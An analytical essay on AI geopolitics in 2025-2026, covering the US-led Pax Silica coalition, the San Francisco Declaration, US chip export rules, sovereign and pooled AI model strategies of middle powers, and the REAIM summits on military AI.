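The United States signed Pax Silica's founding declaration on 12 December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to ANI's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies Central to Global AI* (2025). The stated aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", which VOA explains as reliance on suppliers that could exploit that reliance to pressure their customers. China is the obvious example of such a supplier. It refined 91 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in a commentary in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). The State Department said the coalition was not about isolating anyone.

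| Member | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| United States | Chip design and frontier models |
| South Korea | Memory chips |
| Japan | Chipmaking materials and equipment |
| Netherlands | The only machines that can print the most advanced chips, made by ASML |
| Australia | Critical minerals |
| Sweden | Ericsson's 5G networks, mining and steel |
| United Arab Emirates | Capital, ports and energy for data centres |
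| Israel | Cybersecurity and defence technology |

In March 2026, Sweden became the first EU member to join, according to Pink's *Švedska prva članica EU koja se pridružila inicijativi 'Pax Silica'*. The Netherlands announced its participation on 24 June, and the EU followed a day later. The American order of 12 June was still in force, so it evidently did not deter European governments from closer ties with Washington.

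Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, expected five more countries to join that week, bringing the total to 24, according to Global Times' *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*. One of the five was Kazakhstan, which also signed the founding agreement of China's AI organisation in July. Governments can apparently join both, at least if Washington does not strongly object.

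### Why they joined

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that membership would strengthen his country's trading position. His more urgent reason for being in Washington was to lobby against the Match Act, a bill before Congress that would let the United States restrict ASML's sales and servicing of older chipmaking machines in China. Joining did not settle the dispute, but it gave the Dutch another place to negotiate, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026).

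Israel's government describes its aim as "Collaborative Sovereignty". Erez Askal, head of its National AI Directorate, argued that no country can build technological sovereignty alone, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. South Korea, a founding member, has industries that need Chinese rare earths, so the group's stance on China matters to it. A source familiar with its decision to sign the November declaration stressed that the text does not single out China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*.

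France was the loudest sceptic in the EU and called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Global Times cites. In infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, the political scientist Benjamin Bürbaumer says he thinks the United States wants to secure the whole AI value chain, from raw materials to customers who can pay. On that view, members supply the inputs and buy the finished product.

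### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) gives the full text, in which the signatories agree on two categories of things to protect.

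The declaration defines sensitive technologies as the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, along with the means of producing them. A technology counts as sensitive if "hostile actors" could use it to gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if its "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could create significant security risks. The word "software" is broad enough to include a frontier model. The declaration does not define a hostile actor or specify who authorises a transfer. The US government already decides this for American technology, and the text gives the partners no part in the decision.

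Critical infrastructure covers the physical and digital systems that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, communications networks, energy supplies and logistics platforms. It includes systems that would cause serious harm if they failed or if the data they carry were exposed.

The signatories reaffirm "the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their "respective policies" against undue access, influence or control. The word "respective" means that each country keeps its own rules. But the United States has by far the most extensive controls on AI chips, so in practice the partners would mostly be helping to enforce American policy.

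The declaration promises no access to frontier models. Its opening lines recognise the importance of promoting "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the operative part deals only with protection. A Japanese bank that wanted the next restricted Claude model could not use this text to claim access. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* points out that the declaration is also non-binding and allocates no funds or production capacity.

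The signatories left the practical work to working groups. The State Department has proposed five:

- Policies that encourage innovation.
- The use of AI in important sectors.
- Cooperation on supply chains.
- "Safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security.
- The security and resilience of AI.

Officials discussed what the groups could deliver over the following six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The last group seems the most likely place to discuss access to models for cyber defence. The first group could cause trouble for the EU if American officials use it to argue against the AI Act.

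No EU country was among the first ten signatories. Before the signing, EU governments had objected to the vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Anews reported that Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week. It is unclear whether they did. An explainer that Sky News Arabia published after China's response still listed only the original ten signatories.

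### The American AI exports programme

Pax Silica is mainly about protecting technology, but the United States also promotes sales of it through the American AI Exports Program. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the programme. Groups of American companies offer foreign buyers complete packages, including chips, cloud services, models and applications, and the government can support the packages it selects with finance and diplomacy. A country that buys one gets modern AI quickly but may depend on American suppliers for every part of it.

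In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht supports American exports to allies, and he has co-written a report on how Washington could promote them. But he warns buyers that a supplier could raise its prices or offer a weaker model, ration computing power during a shortage, or cut a country off. He advises governments to negotiate national agreements with developers, because buyers usually cannot enforce the conditions of access in ordinary subscriptions.

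Such agreements would help most with prices and rationing. They would have done little in June, when Anthropic had to obey the Commerce Department regardless of what it had promised its customers. Leicht accepts that no importer can entirely remove the risk of a cut-off. A government could still ask Washington for a written commitment, which neither the San Francisco Declaration nor a contract with a developer provides.

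### The chip rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department released new export rules for advanced AI chips on 16 November, the day after the signing, according to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026). *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) puts the release on the day of the signing. The rules took effect on 19 November.

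They deal with a gap in the older controls. A Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could still rent their computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) translates this into about 750 Nvidia H100 chips:

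12,000,000 ÷ 750 = 16,000 units per chip

A supplier must obtain information about the data centre's customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses, the department presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Chips already in place can also come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such customers. An American export rule can therefore affect which customers a Japanese data centre accepts long after the chips have arrived.

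The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, on the grounds that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore import chips into Singapore more easily than a Singaporean competitor can.

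Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration one day earlier. Israel, another signatory, also faces licence requirements. Factories now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips designed by Israeli companies, unless the designer already has American approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United Arab Emirates still needs licences, with exceptions for approved recipients. So three of the nine partners face requirements that a close ally might have expected to avoid.

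The department has a reasonable case for including Singapore. A trading hub is a good place to disguise a chip's final destination, and a friendly government does not prevent private smuggling. But the decision shows that the United States assesses a country's diversion risk separately from its membership of Pax Silica. The United States also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions.

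### Comparison with the 2025 diffusion rule

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier included 18 close partners, the middle tier limited computing power for most other countries, and the bottom tier included China and other arms-embargoed states. Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea were in the top tier, but the other five partners that signed in San Francisco were not.

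The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, without saying what would replace it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The administration formally withdrew it in the November 2026 rule.

| | Diffusion rule (2025) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Three tiers covering the whole world | Adds five countries to about 40 that already needed licences |
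| Quantity | Limits for most countries outside the top tier | No national limits |
| Remote use | Conditions on where approved operators could place computing power | Licence needed above a threshold for customers from China and other embargoed countries |
| Model weights | New export control | Removes that control |
| Enforcement | None | Since 19 November 2026 |

Most countries are better off under the new rule because they can buy American chips without a national limit. Singapore gains less, since it now needs the licences it had avoided while the old diffusion rule went unenforced. The diffusion rule was more predictable, because a government could look up its tier and its limit. The department now decides applications related to foreign data centres case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

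Removing the control on model weights does not prevent another order like the one in June, because the department still has the power Lutnick used.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had more to offer than most members, and it began making commitments before Pax Silica existed. Its main AI company, G42, promised to stop buying Chinese equipment and to sell its holdings in Chinese companies. The promise to break with Huawei cleared the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft in 2024. In 2025 the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. An Abu Dhabi state fund also provided $600 million of the first $1.8 billion for an American-backed group that invests in critical minerals.

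The returns came in stages. The United States first approved chips for American companies operating in the UAE, then in November 2025 allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, subject to security and reporting requirements. The two countries are also developing a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of countries that it generally reserves for close allies. The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* warns that the benefits for many Emirati companies may be limited. For advanced chips, the position depends on the recipient:

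| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence needed |
| Eight named American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed, unless the department adds them to the approved list |

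The approval for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days. After that, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* explains that the approval expires unless the Commerce Department acts, so the United States can end it by doing nothing. It could also refuse future licences or move the UAE back to a less favourable group. The UAE would find it much harder to undo its side of the bargain, since G42 has given up Chinese suppliers and much of the promised money will already be in American projects.

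Chatham House calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state" and credits it with negotiating real concessions. The chips and the campus support that judgement, but in June the UAE was not on the reported list of countries with access to Claude Mythos, a restricted model. Its investments bought computing power on favourable but temporary terms, without a lasting right to the best models that run on it.

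### Do members help to write the rules?

Mao Ning objected that AI is "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not draw lines along ideological differences. The declaration doesn't mention China or, by itself, place new restrictions on it. The chip rule, however, names China and applies to its companies, so members that help enforce American policy will help exclude them. China's complaint is fair on that point, although Beijing set up its own AI organisation four months earlier.

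Members have had some influence on wording. The declaration uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI, but a footnote, presumably requested by someone other than the Americans, says that for some participants this means "artificial intelligence". The working groups could give members more influence, since they still have to put vague definitions into practice. Al Bayan hopes that the UAE can use its investments to help write the standards. Omran Sharaf, who represented the UAE in San Francisco, asked in the summer for partners to have a role in designing controls.

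The chip rule is a harder test, and members do not appear to have helped write it. The Commerce Department says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work. The department published it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Singapore has until 19 January 2027 to send its objections, the same deadline as everyone else.

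## National, pooled and open-weight models as alternatives

Countries that join the American group are still subject to rules they did not write. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, argued for reducing that dependence at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, five months before the American order that cut off foreign users. In the transcript, *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026), he warned that countries that negotiate alone with a hegemon negotiate from weakness and compete to be the most accommodating. He wanted middle powers to share the cost of resilience, which he thought would be cheaper than each building its own fortress.

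He said Canada was cooperating on AI with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant states and the largest cloud companies. He did not say whether this required a Canadian model, Canadian data centres or just more suppliers. Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for all of these, although each protects against a different danger.

### What governments mean by sovereign AI

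More and more countries want control over the development, use and governance of AI within their borders, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. A government with this goal might try to own a model, control where models run, or make sure it can switch suppliers.

A country owns a model when a company under national control holds the trained parameters. A foreign government cannot simply order that company to withdraw the model. But *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) points out that countries that build models at home still need foreign chips and cloud services.

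India wanted control over where models run when it asked Anthropic to host its models inside the country. A bank in Mumbai could then use a model without sending its data abroad. But even with local hosting, Anthropic would still have had to deny the bank the two models covered by the June order. Data centres can also be attacked. Gupta reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the war that began in February 2026.

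A ministry can switch between AI models without owning any of them. It needs software that works with several models, and either a second supplier or enough computing power to run a replacement itself. These arrangements usually cost much less than building a model, but they work well only if the replacement is good enough.

### South Korea's two programmes

South Korea is making one of the most ambitious attempts to develop a national model. In June 2025 its government launched a competition for companies to build large models with about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. Three of the five original teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. The government planned to give each team about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026. Renting that many for six months costs about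 40 billion won ($30 million), according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026).

The best Korean model scored 47 in August on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several difficult tests, while Claude Opus 5 led with 63. In January the scores had been 32 and 51, according to 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. As a share of the leading score, South Korea's best result rose by about 12 percentage points:

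32 ÷ 51 = 63 per cent

47 ÷ 63 = 75 per cent

That is quick progress, but still far from 95 per cent if the index is a fair measure.

Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the 47 belonged to Motif 3, made by a startup that the government eliminated in the same round. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and experts and users decided the other 60. A government that wants its companies to use the winning model has good reason to ask users. But a country that wants protection against losing access to frontier models should probably give more weight to how capable the models are.

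Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said in October that the gap had widened since Mythos appeared in April, but his ministry's figures show it narrowing from 19 points to 16 between January and August. Both could be true if the restricted models are well ahead of those on the public index. Either way, the government concluded that the competition was too small.

South Korea has proposed a separate frontier project for 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. About 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). Another 25 billion would help attract 20 leading researchers from abroad, according to 조 (2026), in *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진*. The state would take shares in the venture, and the companies would have to match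 its investment. The public contribution alone is about 39 times the 120 billion won that it would cost to supply all three current teams with chips for six months.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says South Korea needs its own frontier AI model to avoid becoming subordinate to other countries, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model* (2026). Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung, however, called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies and aims to come close to the best Chinese models, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. If South Korea met that goal, it would still want American models for the hardest tasks.

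The National Assembly had not yet approved the money when Ryu presented the plan. The ministry hoped to start in March 2027, after a budget vote in December, according to Reuters' *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*.

### France and the EU, Canada and India

| | Public money | Computing power | Main developers | Distance from the frontier in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
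| South Korea | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) proposed for 2027 | 10,000 new chips planned, and about 29,000 others bought or on order | LG, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif | 16 index points |
| France and the EU | €20 billion set aside by the EU for AI computing centres | Shared supercomputers, with much larger centres planned | Mistral | Behind all four Korean models |
| Canada | C$2 billion for computing power, announced in 2024 | A public supercomputer and support for private data centres | Cohere | Behind all four Korean models |
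| India | About 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years, approved in 2024 | More than 38,000 chips at subsidised prices | Sarvam | No model on Epoch AI's 2026 list of notable models |

The comparisons in the last column come from South Korea's announcement of its own results, reported in OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. The ministry had a reason to choose flattering measures, but independent organisations produced both the index and the list. Only American, Chinese and Korean models scored above 40 on the index, and only those countries had models on Epoch's list for the year.

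AI investment plans are hard to compare because they fund different things. The EU's computing centres could serve a company that makes medical software as well as one that trains large models. The €109 billion for AI in France that President Macron announced in February 2025 was mostly private investment in data centres, much of it foreign. A data centre outside Paris owned by a foreign fund gives France some control over where models run without providing it with a model of its own.

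In June 2026 the European Commission presented a technology sovereignty package that concentrated on cloud services, data centres and chips. It too dealt more with where models run than with who builds them, and a law that makes data centres easier to build does not fund the training of a frontier model. The European Parliament and the member states must approve any new laws in the package.

Canada has promised Cohere up to C$240 million from its computing programme. The money will help Cohere compete for business customers, but it is less than a tenth of what South Korea's government plans to put into one project. The magazine Policy Options (2026) called a path outside the reach of the American government and technology companies "ambitious and vital", but questioned whether Carney's AI strategy matched his speech.

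India's programme supports work on Indian languages, which index scores do not measure well. Sarvam, which received subsidised chips, trains its models on these languages. Foreign models' safeguards tend to be weaker in them, so a less capable national model could still be the better choice for answering a farmer's question in Odia. Such a model would be a poor substitute for Mythos in finding flaws in India's payment network.

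### Proposals to pool resources

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some choice over their technology. ECFR wants the EU to start a club with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would share development costs and invest in alternatives to today's language models, such as AI for robots. If one of these worked, the club might reach the frontier without spending as much as the leaders. This approach is risky because American and Chinese companies can pursue the same research with more money.

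Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests a smaller group of India, France and Japan that would combine Indian engineers, French low-carbon electricity and Japanese hardware. It cites Airbus, through which European countries jointly broke an American monopoly on large aircraft, and CERN, where they share the cost of particle physics.

Both precedents show that governments can share a large technical project for decades. But CERN doesn't have to sell its discoveries before a competitor does, and an airline may fly the same aircraft for 20 years. AI developers replace their best models within months, so a joint AI company would have to pay for one expensive model after another, and its members would have to agree quickly each time.

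No one has committed funding to either proposal. The EU has made more progress, since it already pays for shared supercomputers and research programmes. But Chatham House expects these to give Europe some autonomy and bargaining power, not a place among the leaders. It recommends that other groups of countries start with common procurement rules and joint funds for computing power. Nordic countries, for example, could share data centres without first agreeing on how to build a frontier model.

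### Chinese open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model that a government has already downloaded keeps working even if the developer later changes its terms or the developer's home government imposes export controls. This makes Chinese open-weight models attractive to countries that fear another American order, including those that do not particularly trust China.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026 with a score of 58. In a comparison that Xiaomi cited that month, its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the index, GLM-5.3 scored 45 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 44. Artificial Analysis had revised the index since August, so these scores are not comparable with the Korean ones above.

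A six-month lag matters more to some users than to others. A tax office that summarises letters may lose nothing by using a model six months behind the best, but a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest model could lose a great deal. Restricted models make the lag harder to measure because outside testers cannot always compare them with open ones.

Some public bodies already build on Chinese models. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, released a version of its model for Southeast Asian languages based on Alibaba's Qwen. Governments have been warier of services that run in China, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids sending data to China but still has to check how the model behaves.

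States that adopt Chinese open-weight models would depend on China mainly for future versions. China could tell its companies to stop publishing their best models, and the copies already in use would slowly fall behind. The Economist thinks China probably sees AI as a source of geopolitical advantage, as it does rare earths. The Chinese developer also chooses the training data and the original safeguards. Local engineers can retrain a model, but they may not find every political bias or hidden weakness.

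Users also need somewhere to run the model. The Economist recommends local data centres partly because they make a threat to switch to open-weight models believable. But new sites wait on average about three years for a grid connection in India and Britain and about three and a half in Germany and South Korea, compared with two in America. Many of these data centres would also use American chips, which countries such as Brazil and Singapore now need licences to import.

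South Korea could offer other countries another source of open-weight models. Its best model ranked sixth in the world among them in August, and Hugging Face reportedly proposed promoting South Korea as an alternative to the United States and China. Kenya or Indonesia, for example, could then keep a Korean model as well as a Chinese one, and would depend less on Beijing's permission for the next update.

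### Chatham House's four strategies

Chatham House's four strategies differ in what a country must give up and in how they can fail.

| Strategy | What a country does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes hard to replace in one or two parts of the supply chain | Taiwan, through the chipmaker TSMC | It is hard to predict which parts will matter in the 2030s |
| Align | Commits to one superpower in return for access | United Arab Emirates | The superpower's priorities may change |
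| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining power with others | EU | Members must agree, and most still rely on American cloud services |
| Hedge | Combines several foreign suppliers with selected national systems | Japan | It needs skilled staff and may make every supplier suspicious |

Countries can combine some of these options. South Korea specialises in memory chips, belongs to Pax Silica and is building its own models. Chatham House's version of alignment is harder to combine with the others, because a country that commits fully to Washington loses access to some Chinese technology and partners.

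For countries that hedge, Chatham House recommends requiring suppliers to make their systems compatible, setting money aside for emergencies, and negotiating with replacement suppliers in advance. It would reserve full national control for defence and essential services. These priorities are sensible because a gap in a power grid's defences justifies more spending than a six-month lag in a school's homework software.

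### Carnegie's four scenarios

The best strategy also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, uses two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the frontier premium, which is the advantage of the best systems over open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

Carnegie calls the combination of fast progress and a large premium "Chokepoint World". Leading companies find ways to stop others from training cheaper models on their outputs, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Its government then has both a reason to restrict the best models and the ability to do so. The names of the other three scenarios suggest the remaining combinations:

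- "Tiered Access": slower progress with a large premium.
- "Transform or Die": fast progress with a small premium.
- "Adopt for Advantage": slower progress with a small premium.

When the premium is small, a country gains more by using AI well than by building its own. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that middle powers will not win the race to build frontier AI but can lead in adapting it to their governments and economies. This advice works less well in Chokepoint World, where a hospital could reorganise its work around a model and then lose access to the model.

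An open-weight fallback has a similar problem. It works best when the premium is small, but the United States has more reason to restrict models when the premium is large. A government that tests its fallback while the premium is small may therefore overestimate how much it would help during a restriction. Carnegie recommends finding leverage in the supply chain because this helps in almost every scenario, and helps most in the scenarios that are most dangerous for middle powers.

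### How much is insurance worth?

An example with invented numbers shows how the premium affects what a country should spend. Suppose that access to frontier models is worth $20 billion a year to a country, and that it loses 30 per cent of this value when it falls back on an open-weight model. A cut-off lasting a year would cost it $6 billion:

$20 billion × 0.30 = $6 billion

One lasting 18 days, about as long as the June controls, would cost much less:

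$6 billion × 18 ÷ 365 = $0.3 billion

These figures assume that the country can switch immediately. If it has no working fallback, it loses the full value of access:

| | 18-day cut-off | Year-long cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | $1.0 billion | $20 billion |
| Open-weight fallback ready | $0.3 billion | $6 billion |
| Its own frontier model | None | None |

Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a year-long cut-off has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $2 billion a year without a fallback and $0.6 billion with one. The country could reasonably spend up to $1.4 billion a year on the fallback, including data centres, compatible software and practice in switching. After that, owning a frontier model would save at most another $0.6 billion a year. If the likely cut-off would last 18 days instead, the fallback is worth only about $70 million a year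 and the frontier model another $30 million.

South Korea's planned model would not save that last $0.6 billion if it only matched the best Chinese open-weight models, because South Korea can already download those. The planned model would be valuable if China stopped publishing its models, or if South Korea needed a model for military work that it would not trust to a Chinese one. It would also keep skilled engineers in the country.

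The calculation leaves out some of what governments fear most. A superpower might demand trade concessions by threatening a cut-off, even one it never carried out. The losses could also compound if AI speeds up manufacturing as well as research. In June, Anton Leicht told Reed, a podcast host, that a few months' lead in research may not matter much if a new product takes 24 months to reach the market anyway. With faster manufacturing, though, companies with the best models could patent more inventions and improve each product sooner. The premium might then rise well above 30 per cent. At 80 per cent, a year-long cut-off would cost $16 billion in the example, even with a fallback ready.

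### Could middle powers build a frontier model together?

Sceptics have strong evidence on cost. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and The Economist argues that no effort that spends much less is credible. It calls a state-backed attempt to catch up "doomed" and cites Quaero, a search engine that France and Germany announced in 2005 to rival Google.

Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, calls total self-reliance in AI an illusion. Pursuing it can also break useful trade links. For example, South Korea developed its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019. This also shows that a determined state can replace some imports, but replacing a few chemicals is much easier than replacing the whole chain of mines, machines, chips and software behind a frontier model. Liu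 prefers small coalitions in which each member supplies something the others need.

Leicht argues that a country that wants certainty needs its own frontier model if such models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States is too unpredictable to rely on. Every other strategy depends on at least one of these conditions being false. He thinks no single country could afford to build one, and suggests a joint effort starting with the EU, Canada and Australia.

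Leicht estimates that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay. It would need about 3 million advanced chips, 300 times as many as South Korea plans to buy, although South Korea's would be a newer, more powerful type. He says a large group of rich democracies could afford this.

The earlier example helps to show what governments would have to believe before they paid. The project would cost $125 billion a year. With a 30 per cent premium and a 10 per cent yearly chance of a year-long cut-off, it would pay for itself as insurance only if access were worth about $4.2 trillion a year to the members:

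$125 billion ÷ (0.30 × 0.10) = $4.2 trillion

If members were certain of a permanent cut-off, access would need to be worth only about $417 billion a year. The calculation ignores any income from selling the model, as well as the cost of keeping it at the frontier after the four years. Leicht and the sceptics therefore disagree mainly about how likely a long cut-off is and how much better the best models will be.

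Even a coalition with the money would need American help at first. Its chips would come mainly from Nvidia, and the American government could block the sales. Its engineers would also want American coding agents, AI systems that write software, which Leicht considers by far the best. Without these agents, the project would fall further behind while still getting started. Washington could also threaten tariffs, reduce intelligence cooperation, or offer one member generous investments to leave.

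Leicht suggests that members commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure in advance, to discourage them from leaving. That would also make the coalition harder to join, since each treasury would have to pay before it knew whether the project could work. Leicht doubts that any treasury would agree to this today. He would rather see middle powers make themselves hard to replace in the American supply chain, and keep a joint model as a fallback.

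## Rules for military AI

A government that accepts a foreign company's rules for AI in its tax office may find them intolerable in its army, where a model that refuses a request at the wrong moment could get people killed. Military use also raises a fear that civilian uses mostly do not, that the standard-setter may use AI against people in other countries. Most states in the earlier cases wanted access to American models, but on military AI, many also want to limit how the United States and other powers use it.

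The UN's new scientific panel and dialogue cannot address military AI because the General Assembly limited both to non-military matters. Two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, had already started a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

### The REAIM summits

| Summit | Text | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
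| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The figure of 57 comes from Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. Other counts range from over 50 to over 60. None of the three texts is legally binding or bans any weapon.

The Call to Action, published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023), mainly lists concerns, such as unreliable systems, unclear liability and unintended escalation. It also calls for military AI to comply with international law. The Seoul text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), is more specific. It says that humans must remain responsible for what AI does in war and can never transfer that responsibility to a machine. It also says that states should keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision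 to use nuclear weapons.

The A Coruña text turns such principles into tasks for defence ministries. Among other things, REAIM (2026) asks them to:

- Check that AI-enabled weapons are lawful.
- Test each system for defined uses, and write testing requirements into procurement.
- Keep audit trails and set up ways to report incidents.
- Train the people who will operate a system before they use it in the field.
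- Consider ways to communicate in a crisis, to reduce the risk of unintended escalation.

A ministry can train its own staff without help, but it needs the supplier's cooperation to test a closed American model thoroughly, and the text gives it no right to that cooperation.

The A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons, although the Global Commission, an expert body set up after the first summit, had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of their use. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds the omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states want no conditions on their arsenals. The text also leaves out the commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue and a shared network of experts.

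Only 35 of the 85 states at A Coruña signed the declaration on the day, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Dawn, 2026). The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine, but not India or Israel. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. The American absence may therefore have discouraged other countries from signing.

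### The American declaration and the General Assembly

The United States launched its own text at the Hague summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (Stop Killer Robots, *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?*, 2024). Like the REAIM texts, it promotes responsible use and does not seek a ban, but the United States wrote it before asking others to sign up. Bonnie Jenkins, then the American under secretary of state for arms control, invited all states "to join us in implementing international norms" (Tech Newsday, *Over 60 nations agree to address concerns over AI use in warfare*). China's representative, Jian Tan, told the same summit that countries should oppose "hegemony through AI" and work through the UN.

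The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject of military AI to the UN. Their first resolution passed a General Assembly committee in 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with the United States in favour. According to United Nations records, the Assembly adopted their second in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with the United States now voting against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. China did not vote against or abstain on either resolution.

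The second resolution only arranged a three-day informal meeting and a factual summary of what states said there. The American delegation still saw it as an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first of its kind under UN auspices. On the same three days, the G7 leaders met at Evian and discussed how to restore access to American models.

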